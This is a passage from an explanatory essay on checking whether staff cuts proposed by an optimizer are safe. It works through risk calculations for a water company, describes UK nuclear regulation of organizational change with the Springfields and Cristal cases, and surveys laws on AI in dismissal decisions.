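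A plan that removes only part of a set can still raise the risk, because the function then depends on whoever is left. The software should therefore recalculate the probability of harm for each plan the optimizer proposes. If the risk is too high, the software should add a constraint that rules out the smallest harmful combination of cuts, then rerun the optimizer. If the constraint bans only the exact plan, the optimizer can return the same plan with one harmless cut added. Schwind and colleagues' algorithms similarly look for a loss that breaks the proposed team and then exclude teams with that weakness.

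### Whether the clerk's post can go

The water company trains an operator to call out the contractor. It estimates that the operator will fail 10% of the time, twice as often as the clerk. If the clerk's post goes, the repair fails with probability 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the chance of harm per dosing fault becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0298

This is 1.5 times the original risk, compared with 10.5 times if the company cuts the clerk without training anyone. At £1 million per harmful fault, the extra risk costs about £5,000 a year, much less than the clerk's £30,000. The plan also satisfies the coverage rule, because the engineer and the operator give the company two independent ways to get the repair done.

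The optimizer also wants to cut the engineer. The earlier figure for that cut, 7.3 times the original risk, no longer applies because it assumed that the clerk would call the contractor. With both posts gone, the repair fails whenever the operator's call-out does. Nobody maintains the alarm either, so detection fails whenever the laboratory misses the fault:

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

| Plan | Chance of harm per dosing fault | Compared with the original |
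|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0199 | 1 |
| Cut the clerk without training anyone | 0.208 | 10.5 times |
| Train an operator, then cut the clerk | 0.0298 | 1.5 times |
| Train an operator, then cut the clerk and the engineer | 0.19 | 9.5 times |
| The same, with somebody else maintaining the alarm | 0.109 | 5.5 times |

So the company can let the clerk's post go but should keep the engineer.

The operator's 10% failure rate is an estimate. Even after ten successful drills, the true rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, in which case cutting the clerk would roughly triple the original risk. The company has to decide whether it could accept that risk. It could also train the second operator so that the arrangement still works when the first one leaves.

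### Who approves the change

Companies in hazardous industries don't authorize a cut on a favourable calculation alone. They use *management of organizational change*, the formal assessment and approval of changes to staffing or structure. British nuclear sites must do this under licence condition 36. *LC 36*, an April 2026 inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the condition's current wording, which requires a site to maintain adequate financial and human resources, control any change to its organization that may affect safety, and classify such changes by their importance to safety. ONR can order the site to halt a change, and the site may not resume it without ONR's consent.

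ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, expects this power to be used rarely, because sites should consult the regulator much earlier. It describes four categories of change:

| Category | Possible effect if the change goes wrong | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety, on and off the site | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
| 2 | Significant reduction affecting much of the site | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on its agreement |
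| 3 | Minor reduction in one plant or department | Can inspect the site's register of changes and call one in |
| 4 | Negligible or no effect | The same as for category 3 |

The site must choose the category as if its precautions did not exist. The water company would therefore grade the loss of the clerk by the 10.5-fold increase in risk, even though it expects training to reduce the increase to 1.5-fold. Otherwise a planner could avoid scrutiny by promising training that never takes place. ONR also expects someone independent to challenge the category, and a site that is unsure which of two categories applies should choose the higher one.

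Managers could also escape scrutiny by dividing one large change into many small ones, which the industry calls "salami slicing". An optimizer that submits fifty separate cuts would do this without anyone intending it. ONR wants sites to assess the combined risk of related changes, including risks from one change affecting another.

Large changes usually happen in stages separated by *hold points*, where work stops until someone has evidence that it is safe to continue. The water company could set two hold points, requiring the operator to pass a drill before the clerk moves to other work and an unannounced Sunday drill before the clerk leaves the payroll.

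### How one nuclear site let 100 people go

Springfields Fuels, a British manufacturer of nuclear fuel, faced this problem when market conditions forced it to close three plants that made uranium hexafluoride. The plants supported more than 100 jobs, and the company decided to cut about 100 staff. It offered voluntary severance to everyone on site. Relatively few people from the closing plants accepted, so most of those who left came from departments that still needed their work done. The company had to move people from the closing plants into those jobs and retrain them.

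The company prepared one assessment of the whole change and 16 more for the departments that would lose safety posts. For each critical role, a plan set out the training and handover required before the holder could leave. The company budgeted for newcomers to work for several months beside the people they were replacing. It decided when to release people mainly by the percentage of training hours their successors had completed. The US Defense Department's deferred resignations had no comparable link between a person's departure and a successor's readiness.

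Springfields also scored each shift team on its strength, the breadth of its training and any restrictions on what its members could do. Every team had to match its old score after the change. The score is a useful check on general competence, but the company would also need the coverage rule, because an average can hide a missing skill. If ten operators share ten tasks and all of them can do the same nine, their training is 90% complete, yet nobody can do the tenth.

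Outsiders reviewed the site's readiness twice, once before most of the redeployment and again halfway through. At ONR's request, the company tracked breaches of working-time limits, postponed jobs, omitted tasks, and how often staff contacted the welfare manager or trained listeners about stress. None of these was abnormal. These results are good evidence that the remaining staff could handle the daily work, but weaker evidence that they could handle a rare emergency.

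### What to measure and when to reverse

Springfields' indicators would suit most organizations, as would overtime, maintenance backlogs and completed training, which ONR's guide adds. An organization should start measuring several months before the cut, so that it can tell a new backlog from one that appears every summer. It should also count the critical tasks that can be done in fewer than two independent ways, since this count can rise on the day a backup is lost.

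The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum says that some sites review a change a few months after completing it, usually within six. The reviewers ask staff how their roles and workloads have changed and whether the expected benefits have appeared. A review can lead to further action or even to reversing the change. The forum warns that without such a review, later changes may build on one that has failed.

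The organization should decide in advance what would make it reverse the cut, because managers who have promised savings will be tempted to explain away bad results. If a drill fails, the water company should immediately put the clerk back on the task. If overtime rises, it should investigate before reversing the cut, since the rise may have another cause.

ONR suggests that a site should keep the ability to reverse a change for a suitable period if the consequences could be serious. The water company could pay the clerk a small fee to stay on call for six months after leaving. No such arrangement would be enough for some plant closures and outsourcing deals, so the organization needs stronger evidence before it starts them.

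### Gaming, paperwork and delay

Managers who want to cut a post can satisfy the coverage rule on paper by listing a colleague who once watched the job, or by declaring that the task isn't critical. The optimizer makes even honest errors more dangerous, because it removes spare people until each task has only the minimum. Suppose 5% of the names in the table are wrong and the errors are independent. If the optimizer leaves exactly two names for each of 200 critical tasks, about 19 tasks will each have only one person who can do the work, and there is a 39% chance that at least one will have nobody. Somebody who gains nothing from the savings should control the table and test a random sample of the entries before the cuts.

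Approval can also become a formality. *Organisational Change: Learning from Experience* (Braben and Morris, 2019) describes this at Cristal, a chemical manufacturer in Lincolnshire that had been assessing organizational changes since 2007. By 2016 staff commonly completed the assessment after the change, if at all, and many thought its purpose was to make sure that a new employee had a computer. The nuclear forum reports a similar problem at licensed sites, where senior managers still often make changes before having them assessed.

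In 2017, Cristal introduced a new system in which every change starts with 12 short questions, such as whether it affects emergency arrangements or anyone's specialist knowledge. If all the answers are no, the change needs no further assessment. Otherwise the company assesses the risks and separates the actions it must complete before the change from those that can wait. It also counts the changes people make without an assessment, as a direct measure of whether they are bypassing the system.

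Managers, employee representatives and the operators concerned all supported a proposal to merge two operating posts. A detailed review under the new system confirmed that one person could do both jobs when the plant was running steadily, but found that in some situations that person would have to be in two places at once, so Cristal dropped the plan. This is only one example, and Braben and Morris helped to create the system, but it shows that even the people who do a job can overlook what an emergency would demand of them.

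Delay also carries risks. The forum warns that haste leads to poor planning, but also that a slow change adds to stress and workload. A long absence or an unfilled vacancy can become more dangerous than the change that would address it, so Cristal's form covers the risks of doing nothing.

The water company can estimate when waiting is worthwhile. Keeping the clerk for another 20 working days costs about £2,300. Before the operator is trained, keeping the clerk for that time avoids about £7,200 in expected harm, so the company should wait. Once the operator can do the job as well as the company estimates, it avoids only about £400, so waiting longer is not worthwhile.

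### What the law requires

Laws on AI in dismissal decisions mainly protect employees. The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

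The Act also requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Arguably, these include harm to customers who depend on someone the system recommends dismissing, but the Act doesn't explicitly require checks for such dependencies. Its employment category doesn't cover a tool that only selects supplier contracts to cancel, like the one at the VA.

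Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An employer that relies on the exception for contracts or for consent must still let the employee ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A human reviewer might well notice a dependency, but the article does not require anyone to look for one.

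Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, and have required employers to keep the related records for four years. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require many businesses to notify people before using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. People will also have the right to learn how the technology was used and, with some exceptions, to opt out.

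None of these laws requires an employer to find out what work would stop if the person left. The closest requirements do not mention AI. They include licence condition 36 and the American law requiring the Defense Department to analyse workload and readiness before reducing its budgeted civilian workforce. These requirements apply whether the proposed cut came from a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI system, but they cover only organizations whose failure lawmakers already considered dangerous.
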